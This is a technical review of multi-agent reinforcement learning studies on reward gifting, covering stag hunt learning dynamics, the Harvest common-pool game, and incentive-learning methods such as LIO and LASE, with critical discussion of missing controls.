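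The reward therefore doesn't need to reach anyone. If each gift were replaced with an action that destroys 10 of the agent's own reward, the learning equations and basins of attraction would stay exactly the same. Wang and colleagues report no control of this kind, but for softmax learners the outcome follows from algebra. Their exact calculation is therefore evidence about how useless actions that reduce the agent's own reward affect learning, not evidence that sharing reward builds trust.

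Hennes and colleagues had already shown that a useless action can distort softmax learning. Their learner played matching pennies, a game in which it wins by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. With two actions, the learner's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Regret is the reward it lost compared with the best single choice in hindsight. Adding a third action that always forfeited the round made regret grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds.

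Hedge, another learning rule, handled the extra action without difficulty. It changes each logit by the action's reward without multiplying by the action's probability. Under Hedge, the logit for hunting in the example above falls by 1.4 relative to the logit for foraging, with or without gifts, because the reward lost by giving cancels out. Hedge corresponds to the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies spread if they earn more than average. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) credits Bernasconi and colleagues with a formal link between those dynamics and softmax policy gradients. Softmax policy gradients, however, do multiply by the action's probability, and the benefit of gifts here depends on that step.

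### Why a blind push helps hunting

The second term in the formula pushes an agent that mostly forages further toward foraging, so it doesn't inherently favor cooperation. It is zero when plain hunting and plain foraging are equally likely, and two agents that start with all four actions at 25% therefore still move toward foraging.

On balance, the push from giving helps hunting. Without gifts, two agents that start alike need to hunt more than 7/8 of the time before hunting starts to grow. Giving pushes an agent toward whichever action it already favors, so it encourages hunting once the agent hunts more than half the time. Agents that start between these two points would drift away from hunting without gifts, but gifts can keep them hunting. Agents that favor foraging mostly lose nothing, since they would have foraged anyway.

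This also explains why riskier games need larger gifts, at least for softmax learners. With the probabilities from the example, the two terms balance at a gift of 0.8 for r = −2, 5.6 for r = −6 and 10.4 for r = −10. Any larger gift moves the step toward hunting.

A single step toward hunting doesn't guarantee that the agents will end up hunting, because the push from gifts weakens as they stop giving. Wang and colleagues give the same warning about their own plots of single gradient steps. If we follow the equations forward from the example, the agents' total rate of hunting rises from 70% to about 80%. But by then they seldom give, so the ordinary advantage of foraging takes over and they end up foraging.

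If both agents instead start with a probability of 0.55 for hunting without giving and 0.15 for each of the other three actions, they again hunt 70% of the time, but they give 30% of the time instead of 20%. This time the push toward hunting lasts until they hunt more than 7/8 of the time. Above that rate, hunting is the better choice even without gifts, so they keep hunting after the gifts have disappeared. The amount of early giving can therefore decide the result even when the initial rate of hunting is the same.

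Peysakhovich and Lerer prove in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) that this basin also grows as agents put more weight on each other's reward, but in their method a designer changes what the agents want.

### What the Q-network results leave open

This analysis does not apply to the Q-networks, which have no softmax and no factor π(a). Except when they explore, they take the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates were exact, a giving action that reduces the giver's reward would rank low and would not change how hunting and foraging rank against each other.

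Exploration explains a good part of the results without gifts. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies which equilibria agents select when they explore at a fixed rate ε, and notes that this exploration can change an agent's best reply. In the stag hunt at ε = 0.3, an agent that prefers to hunt still acts at random 30% of the time, and half of its random actions are foraging, so it hunts 85% of the time. Against such a partner, hunting earns 1.4 in the low-risk game, 0.8 in the medium-risk game and 0.2 in the high-risk game, while foraging earns 1. Early in training, hunting is therefore the better choice only in the low-risk game, even when the partner prefers to hunt. It becomes the better choice in the medium-risk game once ε drops below 1/4 and in the high-risk game once ε drops below 1/6.

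That fits the observed rates of 25.4%, 8.6% and 0.0%. If each network starts with a random preference, both agents will start out preferring to hunt in a quarter of pairs. These pairs have no reason to change in the low-risk game, but in the high-risk game they have enough time to learn that hunting lowers their reward before exploration fades.

With gifts, most pairs in which both agents prefer hunting from the start seem to keep hunting. The probability that every agent starts with that preference by chance is 25% for two players, 12.5% for three and 6.25% for four. With gifts, Wang and colleagues found rates of 19.0% to 22.0%, 12.1% and 7.4%. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and the two-player rates are somewhat below 25%. But this explanation would account for both the flat rate across levels of risk and the decline with more players.

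The noise that gifts add may keep the pairs together. A Q-network learns from individual rewards instead of averages, and a random gift of 10 is much larger than any other reward in the game. The network credits the gift to whatever action the agent just took, which is usually the one it currently values most. Gifts could therefore keep the estimated value of hunting high until exploration has died down. If so, received gifts affect Q-networks even though they cancel out for softmax learners, and the control with destroyed reward would reveal the difference. The published results cannot settle this conjecture.

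Assurance is harder to explain this way. An agent there does well to choose the better action if its partner does so at least a third of the time. Because that threshold is below one half, some agents that favor the worse action would switch to the better one without gifts. A push toward each agent's current favorite should keep some of them on the worse action, so gifts should make the better outcome less likely for softmax learners. But the Q-networks reached it more often with gifts, by 6.5 points. Wang and colleagues calculated basins only for the stag hunt, so whether gifts make softmax learners do worse in Assurance remains untested.

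### How much the effect is worth

Even with gifts, roughly four out of five two-player stag hunts ended in foraging. Gifting raised the chance of cooperation from almost none to low in the high-risk game, and added about one success for every eight runs in the medium-risk game. It was therefore not a reliable way to get the agents to cooperate.

The gift is also five times the most an agent can earn in a round, since a successful hunt earns 2 and the gift is 10. An agent that hunts successfully and gives without getting a gift back finishes the round at −8. This is possible in a simulation, where rewards can go as far below zero as the designer allows. Agents that could only pass on what they had earned could never give that much. In the worked example above, a gift of 2, everything earned from a successful hunt, would be too small to turn the learning step toward hunting when the risk is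 medium or high.

At medium risk, the gain from gifting falls from 12.8 points with two players to 4.3 with three and 2.3 with four, the largest group Wang and colleagues tested. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of coordinating more agents.

No one appears to have independently repeated these experiments, although it would be easy to do. The code for both the basins and the Q-network training is public, in Stanford-ILIAD's *emergent-prosociality-through-gifting*. Its example script runs 16 seeds by default, too few to measure success rates precisely. At the published rates, 16 runs of the high-risk game should produce about three successes with gifts and none without. In the medium-risk game, they should produce about three with gifts and one without, a gap that could easily vanish by chance.

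The closest later test is in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, whose agents used simulated quantum circuits instead of ordinary neural networks. They played a low-risk stag hunt for 50 rounds per episode and saw both players' previous actions but not the gifts. Over 15 runs with zero-sum gifts of 1, the agents stopped giving. They also did not learn to hunt after seeing cooperation, though agents did under most of the study's other mechanisms. Agents with a gift budget of 10 per episode partly learned to do so. The zero-sum result gives little reason to doubt the earlier findings, because the gifts were a tenth the size of the earlier ones and gifts did not help Wang and colleagues' Q-networks in the low-risk game either.

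The same study also tested the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents with zero-sum gifts ended in mutual defection, just like agents without gifts. In the one-shot version, any learner that settles at an equilibrium must end up defecting. A gift that fades away can move learners from one existing equilibrium to another, but the one-shot game's only equilibrium is mutual defection.

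## Does gifting prevent the overuse of a shared resource?

In the best-known test, zero-sum gifting prevented a shared resource from collapsing partway through training, but it had little effect on the agents' final behavior. Lupu and Precup ran this test in a game called Harvest. Agents could also knock each other out of play with a beam, and this ability explains much of the result.

### How Harvest works

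Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built the original game. Agents move around a grid and collect apples worth a reward of 1 each. Apples grow back only where others remain nearby. At each step, the chance that an apple reappears on an empty site depends on how many apples are within a radius of two squares:

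| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

When an empty site has three apples around it, an agent that eats one gains a reward of 1 immediately, but the site then takes five times as long to refill. If agents eat all three, the site stays bare until the episode ends, normally after 1,000 steps. The agent that eats an apple keeps all of the reward, while the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone who harvests in that area. If the agent leaves the apple alone, another will probably take it.

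In the two-agent version used in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), each agent earned about 0.3 per step when both left each other alone and sometimes waited for apples to regrow, but about 0.06 when both attacked each other and stripped the field.

The beam works much like the one in Gathering. A hit takes an agent out of the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but the target misses its chance to collect apples and the shooter spends time aiming.

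### Measuring how the group is doing

Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures, which Lupu and Precup adopted with small changes. The first is the average return per agent, and Lupu and Precup include gifts in it.

Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect environment reward:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i$$

Here N is the number of agents and $t_i$ is the average step at which agent i collects an apple. Sustainability is about 500 if agents collect apples at an even pace throughout a 1,000-step episode, and about 250 if they collect them all at an even pace by step 500. Gifts do not count toward sustainability, so it is the better measure of the state of the resource.

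Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. With $R_i$ as the return of agent i,

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_{i}R_i}$$

The equality measure is 1 when all agents earn the same. A group can earn a high total even when the split is very unequal. In one experiment on a related game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), a single agent took about 560 of the group's 657 apples.

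Peace is the average number of agents in play at any moment. In a group of ten, a peace score of 6 means four agents are out on average. Since each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, this score corresponds to 160 hits in a 1,000-step episode.

### What happened without gifts

Perolat and colleagues trained independent deep Q-networks. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, because any apple it left would still be there later. Groups instead went through three phases.

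For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were so bad at gathering apples that the apples stayed plentiful. The agents found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it. Then they became good enough at gathering to deplete the field. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and by about halfway through an episode nothing was left to regrow. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals who each pursue their own gain destroy a resource they all depend on.

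From about episode 1,500, the group recovered only because the agents started shooting each other. With apples scarce, an agent could gain by removing a rival. As more agents sat out, fewer harvested at once and the apples had time to regrow. Efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels while peace kept falling. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended considerably lower.

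In another version of the experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the rest stripped most of the map. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also concludes that sustainability in Harvest comes from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint. Anyone who claims that gifting prevents overuse therefore has to show that the agents did more than learn to shoot sooner.

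### Adding a gift beam

Lupu and Precup rebuilt Harvest for ten agents and added a second beam for giving, with the same range as the first. A gift of 1 was split equally among all agents the beam hit, so an agent that hit four others gave each of them 0.25. Agents that were out of the game could not receive gifts.

Lupu and Precup compared zero-sum gifting, the two budgeted forms and no gifting. Each agent was an independent deep Q-network. Agents with a budget could see how much of it remained. All agents looked alike, and none could directly observe which action another chose. For each group, the researchers averaged the results over four sets of hyperparameters (training settings chosen in advance) and tested each set in ten episodes with random starting positions.

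The four groups performed similarly for the first 1,000 episodes. The agents without gifting and both budgeted groups later collapsed to about the same depth and for about as long, roughly from episode 1,500 to 3,500. Returns fell in all three groups, even though the budgeted groups' returns included gifts. The zero-sum agents showed a small dip, most visible in sustainability, and recovered almost at once. They reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the other groups.

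Agents in all three gifting groups gave less over time. With a budget, gifting stayed slightly above zero, but Lupu and Precup explain that these agents sometimes used the gift action to wait once they had nothing left to give.

By the end of training, all the groups had the same peace score, meaning they kept the same number of agents out of play, and about the same equality. Early on, equality was very low among zero-sum agents because they gave away more than they collected, which left some with negative running totals. Equality rose as they gathered more and gave less. Gifting therefore removed a harmful stage of learning but didn't give the group a different way to manage the apples.

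### Did the agents tag each other to avoid giving?

The zero-sum agents' peace score fell much earlier than the others' and leveled off around the time their returns peaked. They were already removing each other from play when the apples began to run short. Yet for most of the time the other groups were collapsing, they fired only about a quarter as often as agents without gifting and less than half as often as those with budgets. Since they still removed more agents, their shots must have been far more accurate.

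Lupu and Precup trace this to random exploration. Agents act randomly at first, so they sometimes give by accident. With zero-sum gifting, an agent loses 1 unit of reward if its gift beam reaches anyone and nothing if it reaches nobody, so it can avoid the loss by tagging the agents in front of it. On this account, agents learn to tag to protect themselves from their own accidental gifts, and they can later use the same skill to protect the apples.

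Perolat and colleagues' agents had eight actions. If giving is added as a ninth, an agent acting entirely at random tries to give about 111 times in a 1,000-step episode. Removing such a neighbor for 25 steps could therefore mean losing up to 2.8 accidental gifts on average, worth nearly three apples. Once only 10% of actions are random, the loss is below 0.3 gifts.

However, Q-learning does not count these savings toward the value of tagging. Its update adds the reward just received to the value of the *best* action in the next state. An accidental gift therefore lowers the estimated value of giving but not of the actions before it, which are valued as if exploration were about to stop. With exact estimates, preventing random gifts would add nothing to the estimated value of tagging a neighbor. Tagging could even look slightly worse, because the neighbor might otherwise have given the agent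 a gift, which would count.

Real networks' value estimates are not exact, especially early in training. If a network still overestimates the value of giving, some of the penalty for giving will lower its estimates for earlier actions. And because one network estimates the value of every action, a penalty for giving near another agent may also lower its estimates for other actions there, which would make clearing the area of other agents look attractive. Lupu and Precup's account could therefore be right, but it depends on errors in the estimates, and they did not test it separately.

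Their other explanation fits the learning rule better. The gifting and tagging beams have the same range, and Lupu and Precup suspect that the same part of the network learns the range of both. Under zero-sum gifting, an agent loses reward for a gift exactly when someone is in range, so each random gift helps it learn where the tagging beam will hit. Budgeted gifts give a weaker signal, since they change only the remaining budget and have no effect once it is empty. Still, budgeted agents needed a somewhat lower firing rate than agents without gifting to remove the same number of others, which is consistent with their having learned a little about the range from giving.

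This explains why the zero-sum agents aimed well. It might also explain why they began tagging earlier. Tagging removes a competitor for 25 steps but wastes a turn if the shot misses, so an agent that had learned to aim by gifting could find it worthwhile while apples are still fairly common.

### Did they also learn restraint?

Lupu and Precup argue that tagging explains only part of the difference between the groups. Zero-sum agents could have much higher returns and sustainability than agents in the other groups with the same peace score, which suggests that they also harvested more carefully.

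To check, the researchers took agents saved at intervals during the original training and tested them with both beams disabled, without retraining the networks. Each agent took the remaining action with the highest estimated value.

All the groups eventually stripped the field. Lupu and Precup note that greedy harvesting is the Nash equilibrium when tagging is impossible, since an agent that holds back only leaves more for the others. But the zero-sum agents took longer to strip it, and between about episodes 1,500 and 3,000 they harvested more sustainably than the other groups and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Their rate of giving leveled off for a while as their harvesting became greedier. Lupu and Precup believe the agents were using gifts to encourage each other to hold back.

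The test shows a difference in harvesting, but not that gifts rewarded restraint. That would require agents to receive more gifts when they left apples alone than when they picked them, and Lupu and Precup report no such comparison. The gift beam also gives every agent in its path the same reward, so a careful harvester gets no more than a greedy one standing beside it.

Early tagging could have produced the same restraint. The zero-sum agents had trained with fewer active competitors, and an apple left on the ground is more likely to remain there if fewer agents are around to take it. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent learned to conserve apples for this reason. The zero-sum agents may have started the test with habits learned when there were fewer competitors, then lost them as training went on.

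Agents without gifting fired about four times as often as zero-sum agents for much of this period, so disabling the beams also disrupted their behavior more. An agent that would have fired has to choose another action, based on estimates that training may have left poor. Retraining every group without the tagging beam, while keeping gifting where it was available before, would give a clearer answer.

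### Generosity or a side effect?

The four groups differ in whether recipients gain from a gift and whether the giver pays for it. One combination is missing:

| Group | Recipients gain reward | Giver loses reward | Collapse during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gifting | No | No | Yes |
| Either budget | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zero-sum gifting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalty with no recipient | No | Yes | Not tested |

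Agents with budgets also received gifts, so receiving gifts was not enough to prevent the collapse. The obvious difference is that zero-sum agents lost reward when they gave. This favors the side-effect explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because budgets also limit how much agents can give, so zero-sum agents may have given more.

Lupu and Precup did not run two controls that would help explain the result. In the first, agents would lose 1 whenever they used the second beam with someone in range, but nobody would receive anything. If these agents also avoided the collapse, the transfer of reward would be unnecessary, as it is for the softmax learners in the stag hunt. The second control would give the two beams different ranges to show how much the result depends on learning to aim.

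On the available evidence, most of the benefit is more likely to be a side effect of the penalty and the shared range. Lupu and Precup suggest that designers could make use of this by first letting agents practice with a peer reward that resembles a difficult action, then introducing the action itself later.

Each group has only four separate results, because the ten test episodes for each set of hyperparameters reuse the same trained agents. Four could still be enough to show a difference. If all four zero-sum results avoided the collapse and all four without gifting suffered it, randomly dividing the eight results into two groups of four would produce that split only 1 time in 70. But Lupu and Precup report averages with the highest and lowest values, not the outcome for each set.

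The agents' anonymity is a more serious limitation for studying generosity. An agent could not tell which agents had given to it, so it could not repay them or refuse to give to those that never gave. Lupu and Precup point out that lasting mutual giving requires some way to identify these cheaters. Their experiment therefore does not show whether agents would keep giving if they could recognize each other.

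### A later test in Harvest

Another group of researchers has since tested zero-sum and replenishable gifting in Harvest, as baselines for their own method. They kept the tagging beam and ran each method 20 times. With six agents, independent learners did about as well without gifting as with either form of it. With twelve, both forms were slightly more efficient and sustainable than independent learning, but their performance still rose and then gradually declined as the agents tagged each other to keep the apples for themselves. A fixed rule for exchanging reward avoided this decline.

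These later agents learned by policy gradients instead of Q-learning, and their episodes lasted only 250 steps. Their gifts reached everyone in view, while the tagging beam pointed in one direction, so giving helped them less in learning to aim the beam. Any of these changes could explain why zero-sum gifting no longer prevented the decline. Adding zero-sum gifts to Harvest is therefore not enough on its own to produce the benefit that Lupu and Precup found.

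## Can agents learn which behaviour to reward in others?

In Harvest, Lupu and Precup's gift beam gave a greedy harvester the same reward as a careful one beside it. To encourage restraint, an agent would have to reward only restraint, and it would first have to learn that restraint is worth rewarding. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that can learn this in small games. Their method calculates how each gift changes the recipient's next policy. It deducts little or nothing from the giver's own reward, so it shows that agents can learn what to reward, but not that they will give up their own reward to do it.

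### Why an ordinary learner stops paying

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game called Escape Room. In the smallest version, one agent must pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door. Leaving earns 10, and pulling the lever costs 1. So does moving to the door while nobody pulls. The episode ends when an agent leaves or after five steps. These are the rewards in the first step:

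| | B stays | B pulls the lever | B goes to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| **A pulls the lever** | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 10 |
| **A goes to the door** | −1, 0 | 10, −1 | −1, −1 |

The best total reward is 9, but each agent earns more if the other pulls the lever. A conditional gift would solve this in theory, because A gains 10 if B pulls the lever, and B needs a gift of slightly more than 1 to do so.

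Suppose that A sees B's action before deciding whether to give it 2. Early in training, B sometimes pulls the lever by chance while A goes to the door. A then earns 10 if it keeps its reward and 8 if it gives. The lever is already down, so the gift only reduces A's reward in this episode. The gift benefits A later, because it raises B's reward for pulling from −1 to 1, and B's next update therefore makes pulling more likely. But A's return counts only rewards from the current episode, so A's learning algorithm never credits the gift with this benefit, however little A discounts future rewards.

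Yang and colleagues tested a giver with a longer horizon in a version of the game where only A could profit. This giver kept its policy fixed over many of B's episodes, then learned from the average environment reward it earned in subsequent test episodes. It improved, though much more slowly than their own method, and it needed a partner that learned fast. A policy-gradient giver with the usual horizon stayed at its worst outcome.

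Ordinary learners can do better when the benefit of a transfer arrives sooner. In *History Matters* (2026), two independent Q-learners took turns choosing whether to take a small loss to give the other a large benefit. They never helped each other without money transfers, but cooperated fully with them. The alternating turns may explain the difference from Escape Room, since an agent can receive help soon after giving it.

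### How LIO looks through the recipient's learning

Yang and colleagues call their method Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO. Each agent has a policy for its ordinary actions and a separate network, the incentive function, for its gifts. This function takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' chosen actions and outputs a gift for each of those agents, so conditional gifts are possible from the start. Yang and colleagues also set the largest possible gift high enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. The agents have to learn which actions to reward and by how much.

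Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and the incentive functions add gifts to the environment rewards.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its environment reward plus the gifts it received.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environment reward in the new episode.

Let θ stand for the parameters of the recipient's policy and η for those of the giver's incentive function. The recipient's update in step 2 is an ordinary policy gradient:

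$$\hat\theta=\theta+\beta\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t\mid o_t)\,G_t(\eta)$$

Here β is the learning rate, $a_t$ and $o_t$ are the recipient's action and observation at step t, and $G_t(\eta)$ is its return from step t onward, gifts included. Because the gifts are part of that return, the updated parameters θ̂ depend on η, and the giver can differentiate through the update:

$$\nabla_\eta J=(\nabla_\eta\hat\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta}J$$

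J is the giver's expected environment return in the new episode. The first factor measures how a slightly different gift would have changed the recipient's new policy. The second measures how a change in that policy would affect J. Their product therefore measures how a slightly different gift would have changed J. If there are several recipients, LIO adds up the products for all of them.

This is a form of opponent shaping. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) splits the gradient in such methods into a direct effect on the shaper's return and an indirect effect through the opponent's learning. Apart from a separate penalty for giving, LIO's gifts have only the indirect effect. LOLA, an earlier method by Foerster and colleagues, shapes opponents through ordinary actions and predicts their next update. LIO instead measures the result of the actual update in a new episode.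 When Yang and colleagues used the same episode for the update and the measurement, the giver earned less and gave more than it needed to.

### What happens in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier shows the calculation at its simplest. Let p be the recipient's probability of cooperating, and let $g_C$ and $g_D$ be the gifts it receives for cooperating and defecting. Defecting earns it 1 more from the environment, so its update is

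$$\hat p=p+k\,(g_C-g_D-1)$$

where k is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and the length of the game. The giver earns 2 more from the environment whenever the recipient cooperates, whatever the giver itself does. Its gradient therefore raises $g_C$ and lowers $g_D$ at every update. Once the two gifts differ by more than 1, the recipient learns to cooperate. When both agents give in this way, both learn to cooperate, and Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

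Agents with neural networks did nearly as well. Over 20 runs of a five-round game, two LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2 per round, the best possible.

When Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, however, the LIO agent defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating. Their joint reward was close to −3. The earlier example of a 1.1 gift had the same lopsided arrangement, but here a learning agent found it by itself. The ordinary learner gives no rewards, so the LIO agent has no incentive to stop defecting. Two LIO agents cooperate because each rewards the other for it, and neither has learned to value cooperation in itself.

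### Can the recipient end up worse off?

The recipient gains from this arrangement only as long as the gifts make up for the reward it loses, and nothing requires the giver to continue them. In the version of Escape Room where only A could profit, the ordinary learner B could always have earned 0 by staying where it was, but its average reward, gifts included, ended below 0. Yang and colleagues explain that early gifts had already biased B toward the lever, and by the time the gifts no longer made up for its loss, B was exploring too little to switch back.

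Kolumbus and colleagues prove that payments leave neither player worse off, but only for learners that eventually do about as well as their best fixed action. B's best fixed action was to stay put, and B did worse than it would have by doing so, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Shaping through actions can be harsher still. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents learned to steer a partner's learning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without gifts. The shapers averaged a reward of 3.97 per step, and their partners averaged between 0.01 and 0.07. Partners that started out defecting needed a longer period of encouragement before the shapers could exploit them. A shaper that uses gifts must at least give something at first, although with LIO this restrains it only if giving reduces its own reward.

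The recipient might also manipulate the giver. LIO assumes that each recipient simply learns from whatever it gets, but a strategic recipient could withhold the desired behaviour until the gifts increase. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes theoretical work on such manipulation, including a model in which an agent misleads the party learning how to reward it. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others, and suggest that recipients might learn to refuse some gifts.

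### How much does the giver pay?

LIO's gifts are not zero-sum, because giving does not reduce the reward used to train the giver's policy. The penalty for giving applies only to the incentive function, and equals the size of the gifts times a weight c. The proof for the prisoner's dilemma omits this penalty, and Yang and colleagues set c to zero in the matching experiment. In Cleanup, the largest game they tested, c was 0.0001, so the penalty for a gift of 2 was 0.0002.

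Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not be penalised for a decision it does not make. That is a sensible way to train two separate networks, but it removes a comparison that a self-interested agent would want to make. If gifts were deducted from its reward, the agent might find that it earns more by doing the work itself or by avoiding situations in which it has to give. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* objects that LIO's gifts do not come out of the giver's own reward and so change the original game. In effect, LIO is a form of budgeted gifting with a cap on each gift but no overall budget.

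Raising c to 1 would probably make LIO agents stop giving. Suppose two agents play the proof's version of the prisoner's dilemma, with the experiment's learning rate of 0.001 and five-round games, and the recipient cooperates half the time. If the giver raises its gift for cooperation by 0.1, one update makes the recipient 0.0005 more likely to cooperate. This adds 2 × 5 × 0.0005 = 0.005 to the giver's expected reward in the next game, but the larger gift subtracts 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 in the current one, which is 50 times as much. The gains might make up for that loss over hundreds of games, but LIO only takes into account the effect of one update. For the gift to grow, c would have to be below 0.02.

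This fits what Yang and colleagues found in practice. If c was too large, gifts fell to zero before either agent could learn the gifts' effects. Values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. In Escape Room they set c to 1 but trained the penalty separately, at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the incentive function.

A giver that looked further ahead could justify giving up more of its own reward to make a gift. Yang and colleagues propose doing this by differentiating through a whole series of recipient updates. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) explains that this is hard because learning amplifies small changes over many updates until the gradients can explode, and differentiating through another agent's learning makes the problem worse. The paper instead estimates which changes raise an agent's return over a long series of matches, without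 differentiating through the opponent's learning. Its agents shape opponents through actions, so it is an open question whether the same approach would support gifts when their full value is deducted from the giver's reward.

### Results in Escape Room

Yang and colleagues ran Escape Room 20 times with two players and 20 times with three. In the three-player game, two agents must pull the lever, so the highest possible total reward is 8. LIO agents came close to the highest total in both games, and also succeeded with five players, three of whom had to pull the lever. Agents that could not reward others either stayed where they were or went straight to the door.

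Agents rewarded the right behavior. Those that ended up at the lever had received gifts for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions. Those that ended up at the door received almost nothing late in training. The division of labor was efficient but very unequal. In the two-player game, where a gift could be at most 2, an agent whose partner left in the first step could earn no more than 1 in total, while the partner kept at least 8 even if it gave the maximum gift.

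The comparison agents had an ordinary gift action. Some could choose only whether to give a fixed amount, and others could give anything from 0 to 2. Both kinds solved the game in some runs and failed in others. LOLA agents with gift actions were also inconsistent. In the version where only one agent could profit, they found the solution in 2 of 20 runs.

Yang and colleagues call this strong evidence that standard reinforcement learning is poorly suited to learning incentives. The argument from credit assignment supports them, but the comparison changes both the learning method and the penalty for giving. The ordinary agents lost the full value of every gift, while LIO's policies lost nothing. A fairer test would also let the ordinary agents give without losing reward. They would then have no reason to stop giving, but they would probably still fail often, because such a gift has no effect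 on the giver's return within the episode and so the giver has nothing to learn from.

### One cleans, the other pays

Cleanup is closer to the resource problem in Harvest. Apples grow on one side of a map and waste builds up in a river on the other. Waste slows the growth of apples and, above a certain level, stops it. Picking an apple earns a reward of 1, while cleaning earns nothing. Every episode starts with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so an agent has to clean first, and while it cleans it is too far away to pick apples.

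Yang and colleagues trained two agents on a 7 × 7 map and a harder 10 × 10 map, with five runs of each method. One LIO agent cleaned the river, while the other gathered almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their environment reward approached that of a pair trained centrally to maximize the joint total. Ordinary learners, with or without gift actions, learned to clean but then competed for the apples, as did agents whose reward fell when they earned more than the other.

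Yang and colleagues tested which behaviour the apple gatherer rewarded by pairing it with three scripted partners at intervals during training. One moved around the river without cleaning, one cleaned successfully, and one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. In tests between 10,000 and 35,000 episodes, the gatherer gave significantly more reward for successful cleaning than for a miss, so it had learned to reward the result and not just the attempt. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses. By then its training partner almost always cleaned successfully, so the gatherer had little reason to keep distinguishing the two.

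The designers made part of this easier by giving the incentive function a signal showing which agents had just used their cleaning beam. The function did not have to discover from images alone that firing the beam was the behaviour to watch, but it still had to learn that this behaviour was valuable and that misses were not. A comparison agent with a variable gift action got the same signal and did worse.

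### What the giver has to know

LIO needs the recipient's policy parameters to calculate the recipient's update, but self-interested agents built by different people would rarely share them. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that estimates the parameters by finding the policy that best fits the recipient's observed actions, then simulates an update. This version solved Escape Room with two and three players, though it learned more slowly.

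The giving agent still has to know what the recipient observed, what reward it earned, and that it learns by policy gradients. Yang and colleagues go too far in arguing that an agent needs this information anyway to give sensibly, because an employer can pay for finished work without knowing how the worker learns. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* requires less modeling, since it models a small set of beliefs instead of all the opponent's parameters, but it assumes a known rule for how those beliefs change.

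### Sharing according to contribution

LASE, the method in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, avoids both the nearly free gifts and the model of the recipient's learning. Each agent divides its own environment reward between itself and the others, so the gifts are zero-sum. It gives more to agents whose actions were better for it than it had expected. Agent i gives agent j the share

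$$w_{ij}=\frac{Q_i(a_j)-\sum_{a'}\hat\pi_j(a')\,Q_i(a')}{(N-1)\,(\max_{a'} Q_i(a')-\min_{a'} Q_i(a'))}$$

$Q_i(a_j)$ is agent i's estimate of its own future return given the action j took, with everyone else's actions held fixed. The sum is the return i would have expected given its prediction $\hat\pi_j$ of j's behavior. If j's action was worse for i than expected, the share is set to zero. The denominator limits the share to 1/(N − 1), so an agent can never give away more than it has earned. To predict j's behavior, i estimates what j can see and works out what an agent like itself would do.

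A LASE agent learns to estimate who has helped it, but it never learns whether giving increases its own reward. LASE agents were still giving in the last 10,000 episodes of training, when ordinary gifts would have faded, but they did so because the formula makes them give.

The formula also rewards cooperation less as it becomes more expected. With two agents in a prisoner's dilemma, i gives j a share of 1 − p of its reward when j cooperates, where p is the probability of cooperation that i predicted. If i predicted 20%, j gets 80% of i's reward, and if i was certain that j would cooperate, j gets nothing. In the version tested, each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 1.2 and its victim −0.2. The paper's update equations converge to both agents cooperating with probability 5/6, or about 83%. Trained agents, which also saw the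 previous round, reached about 93%.

The researchers then ran LASE five times in each of four larger games:

- In a stag hunt with four agents, LASE nearly reached the maximum total of 20.
- In a snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow earns every agent 6 but costs the one that clears it 4. LASE nearly reached the maximum of 120.
- In the Coin game, two agents earn 1 for any coin, but taking a coin of the other's color costs the other 2. LASE agents avoided the outcome in which both take everything, though agents trained on the group's total did better.
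- In Cleanup with four agents, LASE again escaped mutual defection and again fell short of agents trained on the total.

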